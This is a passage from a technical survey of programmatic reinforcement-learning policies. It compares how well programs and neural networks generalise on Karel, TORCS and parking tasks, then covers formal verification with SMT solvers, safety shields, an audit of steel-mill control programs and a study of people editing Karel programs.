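Maze gives the cleanest comparison because the program and the recurrent network received the same inputs. Both solved the small maze, but only the program solved the large one. On FourCorner, the network and the tree kept their returns as well as the program did. Trivedi and colleagues also reported scores near zero for an ordinary network that takes the whole grid as input. Because that input has a fixed size, they had to retrain the network from scratch on the large grid, so its scores show a failure to learn rather than a failure to transfer.

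The last two columns show that writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that it generalises. The LEAPS program for TopOff tops up three markers, so it falls far short on a row with many more. The LEAPS program for Harvester is a fixed list of actions that leaves nearly all of a larger field untouched.

A less well-known test in the same work limited the marker layouts available during training. On TopOff, which has 512 possible layouts, LEAPS scored 0.81 after a search on all of them and 0.67 after a search on 5%. On Harvester, its return fell from 0.45 to 0.01, while the VIPER tree, which has no loops, still scored 0.44. Harvester has 2^36 layouts, so even 5% is about 3.4 billion, far more than the search could try. The drop in LEAPS's return must therefore come from which layouts remained or from luck in the search.

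### State machines that repeat a manoeuvre

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, looked for policies that can repeat a behaviour as often as a task requires, which they call inductive generalisation. In one task, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. With plenty of room it can drive straight out, but in a tight space it has to move back and forth, more times the tighter the space is.

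Their policies are state machines. The policy is always in one of a few modes, and the current mode is its only memory. Each mode $m$ has an action function $H_m$, which turns the observation $o$ into an action. Each pair of modes has a switching condition $G_m^{m'}$, a number that is zero or more when the policy may move from $m$ to $m'$:

$$a_n = H_{m_n}(o_n), \qquad m_{n+1} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{m'} G_{m_n}^{m'}(o_n) & \text{if that maximum is at least } 0 \\ m_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

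A small grammar defines both parts. An action function is a constant or a simple proportional controller, and a switching condition compares sensor readings with thresholds, possibly joined by "and" or "or". For the parked car, the method found this machine:

| Mode | Speed | Steering | Switches when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forwards and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | the car in front is within 0.31 (to mode 2), or the car is far enough out, x ≤ −1.13 (to mode 3) |
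| 2: backwards and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | the car behind is within 0.33 (to mode 1) |
| 3: forwards and right | 1.6 | −0.35 | the car is parallel to the lane, θ ≤ 1.58 (stop) |

The machine alternates between modes 1 and 2 until the car can get out. The number of repetitions isn't fixed, so in a tighter space the machine repeats them more times.

### A teacher that adapts to its student

State machines are hard to train directly because a small change to a threshold can alter the whole sequence of modes. When Inala and colleagues tried to optimise all the numbers at once, the machines did badly even in training. They instead used a non-neural teacher. For each starting position, the teacher is a plan without loops or conditions that applies a sequence of action functions, each for a fixed time. Such a plan works only from its own starting position, but it is easy to improve with gradients,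 provided the equations of motion are known.

The student, a state machine, then has to reproduce all the plans together. This requires working out which segments of the different plans belong to the same mode. Inala and colleagues do this with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each segment belongs to each mode, given the current machine, and refitting the machine given those probabilities. Suppose one segment steers at 0.30 and certainly belongs to mode 1, while another steers at 0.40 and belongs to it with probability 0.65. The new steering value for mode 1 is the weighted average, (0.30 + 0.65 × 0.40) / 1.65 ≈ 0.34. A greedy search finds conditions that would have switched modes at about the right moments.

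There may be many good plans for a given start, and some suit no small state machine. The teacher therefore replans after each round, choosing the plan τ that maximises

$$\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi)$$

$R$ is 0 for a run that reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise. The second term is higher for plans that the current student π is likely to produce. In practice, the method samples runs from the student, keeps the ten best, and penalises the teacher for moving far from them. In one example with two starting positions, the teacher's plans were perfect in both rounds. The student scored −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round, and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second, when the plans had become easier to copy. PROPEL also adapts its teacher to the program, but its programs have no modes.

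Inala and colleagues trained on parking gaps of 12 to 13.5 metres and tested on gaps of 11 to 12. They trained each method five times and kept the run that did best in training. The state machine got out of every test space, while the network, trained with PPO, did well in training but poorly in the test. Giving PPO a network with a memory (an LSTM) made it generalise worse.

The results are more mixed across all eight of Inala and colleagues' tasks, because the networks also generalised on four: the pendulum, the swimming robot, Acrobot and MountainCar. On those tasks the test changed a physical property, such as a mass, a length or the power of an engine, and the pendulum needs only a rule with no memory, which is to push in the direction it is already swinging. The networks failed on the parking task, on two obstacle courses that doubled in length, and on a cart-pole task that was extended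 from 5 seconds to 300 and given a longer pole. These four tasks are closer to what Inala and colleagues meant by repetition.

In another experiment, they widened the range of parking gaps in training until it included the test range. The network's test performance first rose and then fell, because it could no longer learn the training task well. By then nothing in the test was new to it, so it was failing to learn rather than failing to generalise.

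### Slower networks finish the unseen tracks

Rajabpour and colleagues (June 2025) repeated three of these comparisons after making small changes to the networks' training. In TORCS, they suspected that the programs transferred because they drove slowly. A network that has learned to drive at full speed on a fast track will fail on one with sharp bends. They added a factor β to the reward and lowered β from 1 to 0.5, which teaches the car to drive more slowly. The network kept all 29 sensors.

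| Trained on | Networks that learned to finish a lap there | Of these, finished the unseen tracks |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | 10 on G-Track-2, 9 on E-Road |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | all 4, on both Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen |

So a network can transfer between these tracks without a program's form or its few inputs. But most of the networks never learned their own training track. Counting those, only about a third of the G-Track-1 networks and a quarter of the Aalborg ones finished an unseen track, whereas the NDPS programs did so with all three seeds tested. Caution may also have made learning harder, since the failure rates on the training tracks, 57% and 73%, are well above the neural drivers' crash rates there in 2019. But the implementations were separate, so the reward may not be the cause.

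Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would also stop transferring to other tracks if the search found programs that drove faster. This would be worth testing by tuning a program for speed on one track and running it on another.

### A network that remembers one action

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local observations as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The last action provides much of the information that a program gets from its current position in its code. On a marked square in TopOff, for example, the robot should add a marker if its last action was `move`, and move on if it was `putMarker`.

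The network had one layer of 32 units and trained for 2 million steps. On the 100 by 100 grids, over 30 seeds, it scored 1.00 on StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorner, and 0.04 on Harvester. That beats LEAPS on TopOff and FourCorner and equals it on StairClimber and Maze. For Maze, it trained on just five random mazes, with the goal in every possible position. A robot that senses only nearby squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn many other patterns, most of them useless on a larger map.

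Sparse observations can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network of 2021 had them too and its score still fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on Maze. The difference was in memory. A recurrent network can store anything about the run so far, including its length, and may come to rely on something that holds only on small grids. A policy that remembers only one action has little such information to rely on.

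The action limit made Harvester an unfair test of both kinds of policy. Rajabpour and colleagues allowed 10,000 actions per run, but the large field has nearly 10,000 markers, and each takes one action to pick up and usually another to reach. Even a perfect policy could have collected only about half of them, though the score of 0.04 is still far below that.

LEAPS is also a weak representative of programs by now, because hill climbing has solved all of the original small tasks and a short loop solves TopOff on a row of any length. The Karel results to date suggest that both programs and neural networks can solve the large grids, but that neither did so reliably with the training methods of 2021.

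### Parking: two measures, two winners

Parking was harder for both kinds of policy. Rajabpour and colleagues used Inala and colleagues' method to train 30 state machines, also trained 15 deep Q-networks, and tested each policy from 100 starting positions.

| Measure | State machines, training gaps | Test gaps | Networks, training gaps | Test gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policies that solved all 100 starts | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
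| Average share of starts solved | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The state machines do better in the test on the first measure, and the networks do slightly better on the second. The results differ because the machines' successes were concentrated in two of the 30 machines, which solved every test start, while the other 28 averaged only about 10%. The networks' successes were spread over policies that each solved some starts, and no network solved them all.

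The right measure depends on how the policy will be used. Someone who can train 30 policies and keep the best would prefer the state machines, because the two that were perfect in training were also perfect in the test. Six networks were also perfect in training, but each failed on at least one tighter space. Both are poor choices for someone who has to use the result of a single training run.

The retest also makes the 2020 result look lucky. If only 2 machines in 30 are perfect, a batch of five contains a perfect one about 29% of the time. The two groups may have used different settings, but keeping only the best of five runs still hides how often the method fails.

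### Form, inputs or caution?

These experiments suggest different explanations for different tasks. On the race tracks, driving cautiously was enough for some networks to transfer, so the programs' advantage probably had much to do with how weakly they optimised the reward. On Karel, restricting the network's inputs and memory was enough for it to generalise. Only in the parking task might the form of the program still explain the advantage, and those results are based on two successful machines.

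However, the effect of a policy's form is hard to separate from the effect of its inputs. NDPS could have used any of the 29 sensors, and its search settled on two. For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues chose the network's inputs by hand, knowing what had worked for programs. Networks tend to use every input they get, including those that correlate with the right action only in training. A language that makes short programs easy to find discourages this, even when nobody knows in advance which inputs matter. A designer who does know can get the same advantage with a network by giving it only those inputs.

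In 2026 the same group published a revised version of their paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, with the stronger conclusion that networks can match or exceed the programs on these benchmarks. For parking, the 2025 figures support this conclusion only on the average measure. The revision also proposes that generalisation requires a policy class that contains a policy that generalises, and a search that can find it.

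Inala and colleagues had asked for nearly the same two properties in 2020, calling them "realizable" and "identifiable". They believed that state machines had both and that neural networks lacked the bias towards policies that generalise. Both groups accept that the choice of policy class matters. They disagree only about whether ordinary networks, trained with some care, meet the two conditions on tasks as simple as these.

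### SparseMaze

If the old benchmarks are too easy to separate programs from networks, a better one would need to include something that is hard for networks to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues propose SparseMaze, a Karel maze with corridors two squares wide. The robot often has no wall beside it to follow, so it needs to remember where it has been. Shortest-path algorithms do this with a stack or a queue, which can grow as long as the problem requires. Karel's language has no stack or queue, so most of the programs in the earlier sections couldn't do this either.

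A recurrent network and FunSearch, which used the language model Qwen 2.5-Coder to write Python programs, were both trained on 20 by 20 mazes and tested on 100 by 100 mazes. The network averaged 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones, over 30 seeds. FunSearch scored 1.00 on both. After 21 iterations it had produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal.

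This was a single run of FunSearch, and Rajabpour and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also note that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant squares, since the next square in the queue may be on the other side of the maze. The program avoids this problem by planning before it moves. It reads the position of every wall and the goal from the simulator, finds a path, and returns the whole list of actions.

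The comparison is much less informative because the prompt told the language model how to get the full map, while the network seems to have had only local senses and its last action. Rajabpour and colleagues criticised the same kind of mismatch in the earlier Karel experiments, but here it favours the program. A network with the map as its input might still fail, but that experiment is missing. The network also failed on the small mazes, so its score on the large ones can't be used to measure transfer. The project page for *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* still presents SparseMaze as the proposed benchmark.

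Evidence from language models gives some support to the idea that programs generalise better. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, studied models that solve shortest-path problems directly, without writing a program. The models coped well with unseen maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend this limit, and neither did extra computation at inference time. Those models are very different from a small Karel policy, but a loop with a queue avoids their weakness because the same code can handle a path of ten steps or a thousand.

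*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (November 2026) also tests longer problems, in a survival game where the player gathers resources and makes tools. A "goal compiler" turns a goal into a program for a fixed machine, and the program then runs without a language model. The test goals combine several stages and constraints, in sequences longer than any in training. The meaning of each task and the monitor that checks progress are given in advance, and the code search only adapts how the controller uses its existing skills. Some of the ability to handle longer goals is therefore built in before the search begins, so a fair comparison with a neural network would need to give it the same skills and monitor.

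## What has been proved about programmatic policies

A proof about a policy covers every situation in a stated range, whereas tests on new tracks or larger mazes sample only a few of the situations the policy might meet.

### What a proof needs

A proof requires a policy in a form that a solver can process and a property written as a formula. Some properties concern only the policy's actions, such as a limit on how far the steering can change from one step to the next. Others concern what happens over time, such as whether a car stays on the track. Proving these also requires a model of the environment, meaning equations that give the next state for every state and action, and the proof holds only as far as those equations are accurate. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make a similar distinction between stepwise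 and multi-step guarantees. They also distinguish formal guarantees, which this section covers, from probabilistic ones.

Most of the proofs below use an SMT solver such as Z3. The solver receives the policy together with the opposite of the property, and looks for numbers that make both true. Take this policy, with the claim that its action is never above 2 when x lies between 0 and 10:

```
if x <= 3 then 0.5 * x else 2
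```

The solver looks for an x between 0 and 10 that gives an action above 2. In the first branch the action is at most 1.5, and in the second it is exactly 2, so no such x exists and the claim is proved. If the claim were that the action is never above 1.9, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 4. The solver searches through combinations of true and false values for the conditions and uses arithmetic to rule out the impossible ones. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, so small policies are much easier to check.

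### Bounds on the driving programs

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of stepwise property in 2018. The first is smoothness. For the Aalborg accelerator program, if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the accelerator changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

This bound can be checked by hand. If the engine speed changes by 0.006, the derivative term changes by 48.79 × 0.006 ≈ 0.293 and the proportional term by about 0.024. The car may also cross into or out of the narrow band around the centre line, which switches the target between 0.40 and 0.44 and adds about 0.161, for a total of 0.478. Since the accelerator only runs from 0 to 1, it could jump by almost half its range without violating the bound, even when the engine speed hardly changes.

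The corresponding limit for a steering program is 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1. This program is presumably different from the Aalborg one quoted earlier, because that one's derivative gain of 49.98 would allow a change of about 0.30.

The second kind of property bounds the actions. For engine speeds between 0 and 1 and track positions between −1 and 1, the accelerator output lies between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering output between −101.08 and 101.08. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are of little use in TORCS, because the simulator cuts every action back to its permitted range. Such bounds could matter on a machine without that limit.

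These proofs don't include a model of the car and the road, so neither property shows that the car stays on the track.

### A game of Pong that never ends

Bastani and colleagues had a model of their one-paddle version of Pong, and they set out to prove that VIPER's 31-node tree never loses.

The state consists of five numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle reaches 4 units to each side of its centre. The ball's vertical speed is constant, at between 1 and 2 units per step, but its vertical direction can change. The player loses when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

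A game can last forever, so checking it step by step would never finish. Bastani and colleagues instead used an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true throughout play. Their invariant is that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be there again within 40 steps. The limit is 40 because the slowest ball takes 20 steps to fall from top to bottom and 20 to climb back. If this is true for every state with the ball in the upper half, it applies again after each return, so the game never ends.

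The formula takes four steps to build:

1. Divide the states into regions $S_1, \ldots, S_k$, so that within each region the ball and the paddle move according to a single linear rule $\beta_i$. In one region, for example, the ball is falling through open space and the tree moves the paddle left.
2. Describe step $t$ by saying that whichever region the last state was in, its rule gives the next state:
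$$\varphi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\big(s_{t-1} \in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = \beta_i^{T} s_{t-1}\big)$$
3. Let $\psi_t$ mean that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$.
4. Combine them into the claim:
$$\Big(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40} \varphi_t\Big) \wedge \psi_0 \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{40} \psi_t$$

(The paper prints "or" instead of "and" between the regions in step 2. With "or", almost any motion would satisfy the formula, because every state lies outside most of the regions.)

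Z3 then searches for a game that obeys the rules and in which the ball starts in the upper half and never returns there. This means finding values for 41 states of five numbers each. Bastani and colleagues made the problem smaller by considering only games that start with the ball falling and checking only whether it later rises, since nothing in the model can stop a rising ball.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Testing had not revealed this problem, since the tree played perfectly in all 50 test games.

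Bastani and colleagues traced the loss to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and repaired it by adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer one. In a separate repair, they made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game but not the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The neural teacher doesn't lose from the starting state that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it loses from another.

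They couldn't attempt the same proof for Atari Pong, because they had no equations for how that game behaves.

### Cart-pole: ten steps and a small stable region

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. The tree has to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, and the property is that the pole never leans further than some limit $y_0$. The cart never returns to an earlier state, and Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for it, so they checked only the first ten steps:

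$$s_0 \in [-0.05,\, 0.05]^4 \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{10} |\theta_t| \le y_0$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the pole's angle at step $t$, and the starting state can be any in which all four readings are within 0.05 of zero. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 proved the property in 1.5 seconds.

The proof covers only the first ten of an episode's 200 steps. *VESPA* (2026) describes a method for verifying tree policies and adapting them where verification fails. It confirms the ten-step result but reports concrete unsafe states at later steps. Its own cart-pole proofs also end before step 200. *VESPA* cites work from 2024 that uses Veritas, a solver made for trees, to cover an unlimited number of steps.

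Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal, with the pole upright and the cart at rest in the middle. Neither the tree nor its neural teacher was stable, although both had a perfect return. A policy gets a perfect return if the pole doesn't fall, even if the pole and cart never stop wobbling.

They therefore used a different teacher, a control-engineering method that computes a stabilising controller from the equations of motion, and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. For a system that obeys $\dot{x} = -x$, $V = x^2$ works because its rate of change is $-2x^2$. If such a function exists in a region around the goal, a system that starts there must settle at the goal.

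The search for the tree's function took 3.9 seconds. The function guarantees stability whenever all four readings are within 0.03 of zero, which for the pole means a lean of about 1.7 degrees if the angle is in radians. That box has only 13% of the volume of the starting states in the ten-step proof, although the full stable region extends somewhat beyond it. The equations were again approximate, though more accurate than the linear ones. An exhaustive method had verified a region only 10^-15 times as large after more than ten minutes.

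### How wrong can a reading be?

The robustness radius of a policy in a given state is the largest ε such that the policy's action stays the same when every reading is off by less than ε. Robustness concerns a single step, so checking it requires no model of the game, and Bastani and colleagues could test it on Atari Pong.

For a tree, one can find the radius by measuring the distance to each leaf that gives a different action. Consider a tree with three leaves, where d is the distance from the ball to the paddle and v is the ball's speed:

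```
if d <= 5 then (if v <= 2 then stay else down) else up
```

In the state d = 5.4 and v = 0.5, the action is "up".

| Other leaf | Conditions | Change in d | Change in v | Distance (the larger change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | d ≤ 5, v ≤ 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| down | d ≤ 5, v > 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The nearer leaf is 0.4 away, so the radius is 0.4. Bastani and colleagues find each distance with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The paper writes this program as a maximisation, but finding the nearest point requires minimising ε. There is no largest ε, because if one value satisfies the constraints, every larger value does too.

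For the 769-node Pong tree, the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds. The 7,967-node tree that plain DAgger needed for the same perfect score took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so the smaller tree was also faster to verify.

Robustness by itself says little about quality. A policy that always moves up has an infinite radius and loses every game.

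### Neural verifiers have caught up on some tasks

Bastani and colleagues compared these times with those of Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks. On a small network trained separately for Pong, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. It found the radius only to within 0.1. Verma and colleagues judged their neural driver too large and complex for the verifiers of the time.

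These comparisons are now out of date. The best current tools calculate upper and lower bounds for every unit in a network, layer by layer. If a unit computes x − v, and both inputs are between 0 and 1, its value lies between −1 and 1. When the bounds at the output are too loose to decide whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as x − v above zero and x − v at or below zero, and tightens the bounds in each. Much of this computation runs on graphics processors.

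The tools compete annually. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 took part in the next round. One benchmark uses the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons each, on which Reluplex was originally tested. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

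Verifiers can handle much larger networks when those networks are trained to be easier to verify. During preparation of a benchmark, α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers. It timed out on only 5% of them, and on 14% for the hardest of the six networks. In the competition's main track, it produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect. Another tool had 94 incorrect results, so the reliability of a verifier's proofs depends on the quality of its code.

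Neural verifiers now also handle properties over time. In one benchmark, the task is to verify the stability of a neural controller that flies a simulated quadrotor. Another covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must check whether the system stays safe when it starts from any state inside a learned boundary. The benchmark designers build the equations of motion into the network, so a single tool can check the controller and the equations together. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of a neural policy except exhaustive search.

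Programs have therefore lost part of their original advantage. Marzari and colleagues still describe the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to using them in safety-critical work, and *VESPA* notes that trees remain easier to verify because each test splits the states by a single reading. But trees can get large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,801 leaves per agent at a depth of 15. Two such agents acting at once can produce up to 3.2 million combinations of leaves in a single step.

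### Searching for a program and its proof together

The 2018 methods trained a policy first and tried to prove something about it afterwards. If the proof failed, a person had to work out what to change. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, put the verifier inside the search. Their programs choose between simple formulas, usually linear ones, and the method builds them as follows:

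1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet, and consider a region around it.
2. Search for a linear formula that acts like a neural teacher, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state.
3. Look for an invariant that proves the formula safe from every starting state in the region.
4. If there is none, halve the size of the region and go back to step 2.
5. If there is one, store the formula with its invariant. Repeat from step 1 until the invariants cover all starting states.

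The invariants are barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a polynomial $E$ of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. $E$ therefore stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

In one example, a controller has to steady an oscillator with position x and speed y, which may start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both must stay between −5 and 5. The method first found the formula 0.39x − 1.41y. Its certificate has a value of about 1,129 at x = 2.249 and y = 2, so the first proof doesn't cover that starting state. The method then found a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose certificate has a value of about −164 there. The final program applies the first formula where the first certificate is zero or negative, and the second formula where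 only the second certificate is. The two proofs together cover all the starting states, though neither does alone.

### Shields

A proof about a program doesn't carry over to the network it imitates, but Zhu and colleagues use the program as a "shield" that protects the network while the network runs. At each step, the system predicts where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the proven region, the network acts. Otherwise, the program takes over for that step.

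Shields were tested on 15 control tasks. On seven of them, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight, each tested with 1,000 runs of 5,000 decisions. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
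|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight cars in a convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shields prevented all the failures. They usually slowed the computation by 2% to 10%, and by 21% on the oscillator, where they intervened most. Even there, the program took over in fewer than 2% of decisions. The shielded network settled faster than the program alone on every task, so using the program only as a backup kept most of the network's performance.

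A shield can also be replaced when conditions change. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 centimetres, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Building a new shield took four minutes and prevented the failures, whereas training the large networks in this test took at least 25 minutes.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. For the pendulum, the method found no certificate of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight-car convoy, which has 16 state variables, searching for a certificate of degree 8 was too slow. The guarantee depends on the equations of motion, because the shield uses them both in the proof and to predict the next state.

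These shields are built only after training, so they can't prevent accidents while the network is learning. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with REVEL, which builds on the PROPEL loop. REVEL starts from a hand-made safe program and repeats three steps. First, the program becomes a shield around a network that imitates it. Next, the network learns from practice behind the shield. Finally, a search finds a new program that is closer to the network's behaviour and still provably safe, which becomes the next shield.

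To prove a program safe, REVEL tracks a box that is certain to contain every state the system could reach. If the box never includes an unsafe state, the system can't reach one. The box may also include states the system can't reach, so REVEL sometimes fails to prove that a safe program is safe.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, the algorithm behind the first neural drivers, and with CPO, an algorithm designed for safe learning. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules during training on eight of ten tasks. On one simulated road, DDPG broke them about 1,130 times per run and CPO about 8,526 times. REVEL matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks. On four tasks, it also beat a version of itself that never updated its first shield, so updating the shield was worthwhile. In a task with an obstacle, the fixed shield forced a sharp bend in the path, while REVEL's path was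 smooth.

The guarantee took extra computing time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time finding new shields. It also needs a fixed worst-case model of the environment, which Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand for each task. If the real environment can behave in ways that model doesn't cover, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Auditing 174 programs for a steel mill

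Siboni and colleagues built an automatic audit of their 174 Python programs for the simulated rolling mill. It inspects the code, uses Z3 where it can, and otherwise runs the program on 207 test inputs. The median audit took 0.05 seconds.

Z3 proved three safety properties for every program: it never rolls the slab thinner than the target, never exceeds the mill's limit for a single pass, and never outputs a negative reduction. Before each pass, the simulator gives the program a list of permitted reductions and enforces it. The proofs show only that every reduction on the list satisfies the three properties, so they would hold for any program that respects the list. They also assume that the program finishes without an error.

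The properties cover only the program's outputs, not the forces that result. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's force limit twice and its torque limit 11 times.

The audit also contained errors. An early version wrongly reported a proof, for 63 programs, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, although the translator can't handle the arrays that determine the reduction. When the translator reached an assignment it couldn't translate, it kept the variable's old value. For the best program, that value was a reduction of zero, so Z3 correctly proved that zero is never less than zero. The real program breaks the rule, because with a target of 5 mm it removes 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm from one of 7.05 mm.

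Siboni and colleagues changed the translator to treat such values as unknown, so the property is checked only on the test inputs. Those inputs exposed 13 programs that violate the property but missed the best program, which also violates it. Another property had passed for all 174 programs because its formula compared a fixed expression with itself. After the formula was corrected, Z3 proved the property for 98 of them.

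The best program also had a fault that no property could reveal. On one job, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, there were 3.400015 mm left to remove, but the list allowed at most 3.4 mm. The program makes its final pass only if the whole remainder is permitted, so it fell back on its ordinary rule, which gave a reduction of 0.5 mm. Reductions below 1 mm have no effect in the mill, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated this output until the episode ended. This or a similar fault caused the five stalls mentioned earlier.

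A stalled program never rolls a slab too thin, so it satisfies all three safety properties, as would a program that never rolls at all. Siboni and colleagues propose an additional rule that the program must remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is permitted. The audit would not have covered this job, because the 2 mm target is outside its range of 5 to 15 mm. But the rule would also have caught the 0.7 mm pass at 7.05 mm, which is inside that range and which the mill would ignore for the same reason.

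## Can people read and edit these policies?

A solver can check a program that nobody understands, so the proofs in the previous section don't show that people can read these policies. In 2018, Verma and colleagues presented readability as a benefit of the language itself and printed their driving programs as examples. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) write in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that researchers in the field commonly do this, showing a few programs and calling them interpretable. They add that a neural network also counts as a program in some languages, so writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that people can read it.

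### Tracing, simulating, predicting and changing

"Readable" can refer to at least four abilities:

- **Tracing:** working out why the policy chose its action in one given state.
- **Simulating:** carrying out the policy by hand over a whole run.
- **Predicting:** foreseeing how it will behave in new situations without running it.
- **Changing:** editing it so that the intended behaviour changes and nothing else breaks.

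INTERPRETER, the tree-extraction method from 2024, produced this small program for Atari Pong (slightly condensed here). It scores 15.5 out of a possible 21.

```
gap = Player.y - Ball.y
if gap <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:   RIGHT
    elif gap <= -0.81:    LEFT
    else:                 NOOP
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:   LEFT
    else:                 RIGHT
elif Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and gap > -0.43:   RIGHT
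else:                     NOOP
```

Suppose the gap is −0.30, `Ball.x` is −0.20 and `Enemy.y` is 0.40. Three tests lead to `RIGHT`, which in Pong moves the paddle up. The tree has only seven leaves, so a reader can also predict what happens if the enemy stops moving at that height. The paddle keeps climbing until it is well above the ball, whichever way the ball is going, as long as `Ball.x` stays at or below 0.05.

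The 769-node Pong tree that VIPER extracted has 385 leaves. If it is roughly balanced, tracing one decision takes about nine tests, or 45 seconds at five seconds per test. To find out whether the paddle ever moves away from the ball, a reader may have to go through all 384 tests, which would take 32 minutes, and remember which combinations lead where. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one test to a typical trace but doubles the amount to read. Kohler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that anyone can list the rules behind a single decision by a VIPER tree, but people can't do a deep tree's computations themselves.

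Prediction can also fail with short, clear code. The best steel-mill program was ordinary Python, but that didn't prevent it from stalling.

### Three people repair Karel programs

In 2021, the LEAPS team ran the most direct test of editing. They gave three people a mediocre LEAPS program for each of three tasks. The participants had programming experience but didn't know Karel or the tasks. They had 30 minutes per program, including time to learn the language. They first changed up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three. The table shows the average returns.

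| Task | Original program | Up to 3 edits | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The average improvement was 97% with three edits and 125% with five, but most of it came from the FourCorner task. On the other two tasks, the averages were 46% and 53%.

These people clearly could improve the programs by hand, which nobody can do with a network's weights. It is less clear how much they had to understand to do it. The editing screen animated the current program and showed its return, so they could work by trial and error, much as hill climbing does. There was also no comparison group that wrote programs from scratch. The original FourCorner program turns right more than 20 times in a row and then puts down a marker. In one repair, the person left the turns in place and added a loop that repeats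 four times, each time walking nine squares, putting down a marker and turning. That loop solves the task by itself, though only on a grid of that size.

### Edits to Atari programs

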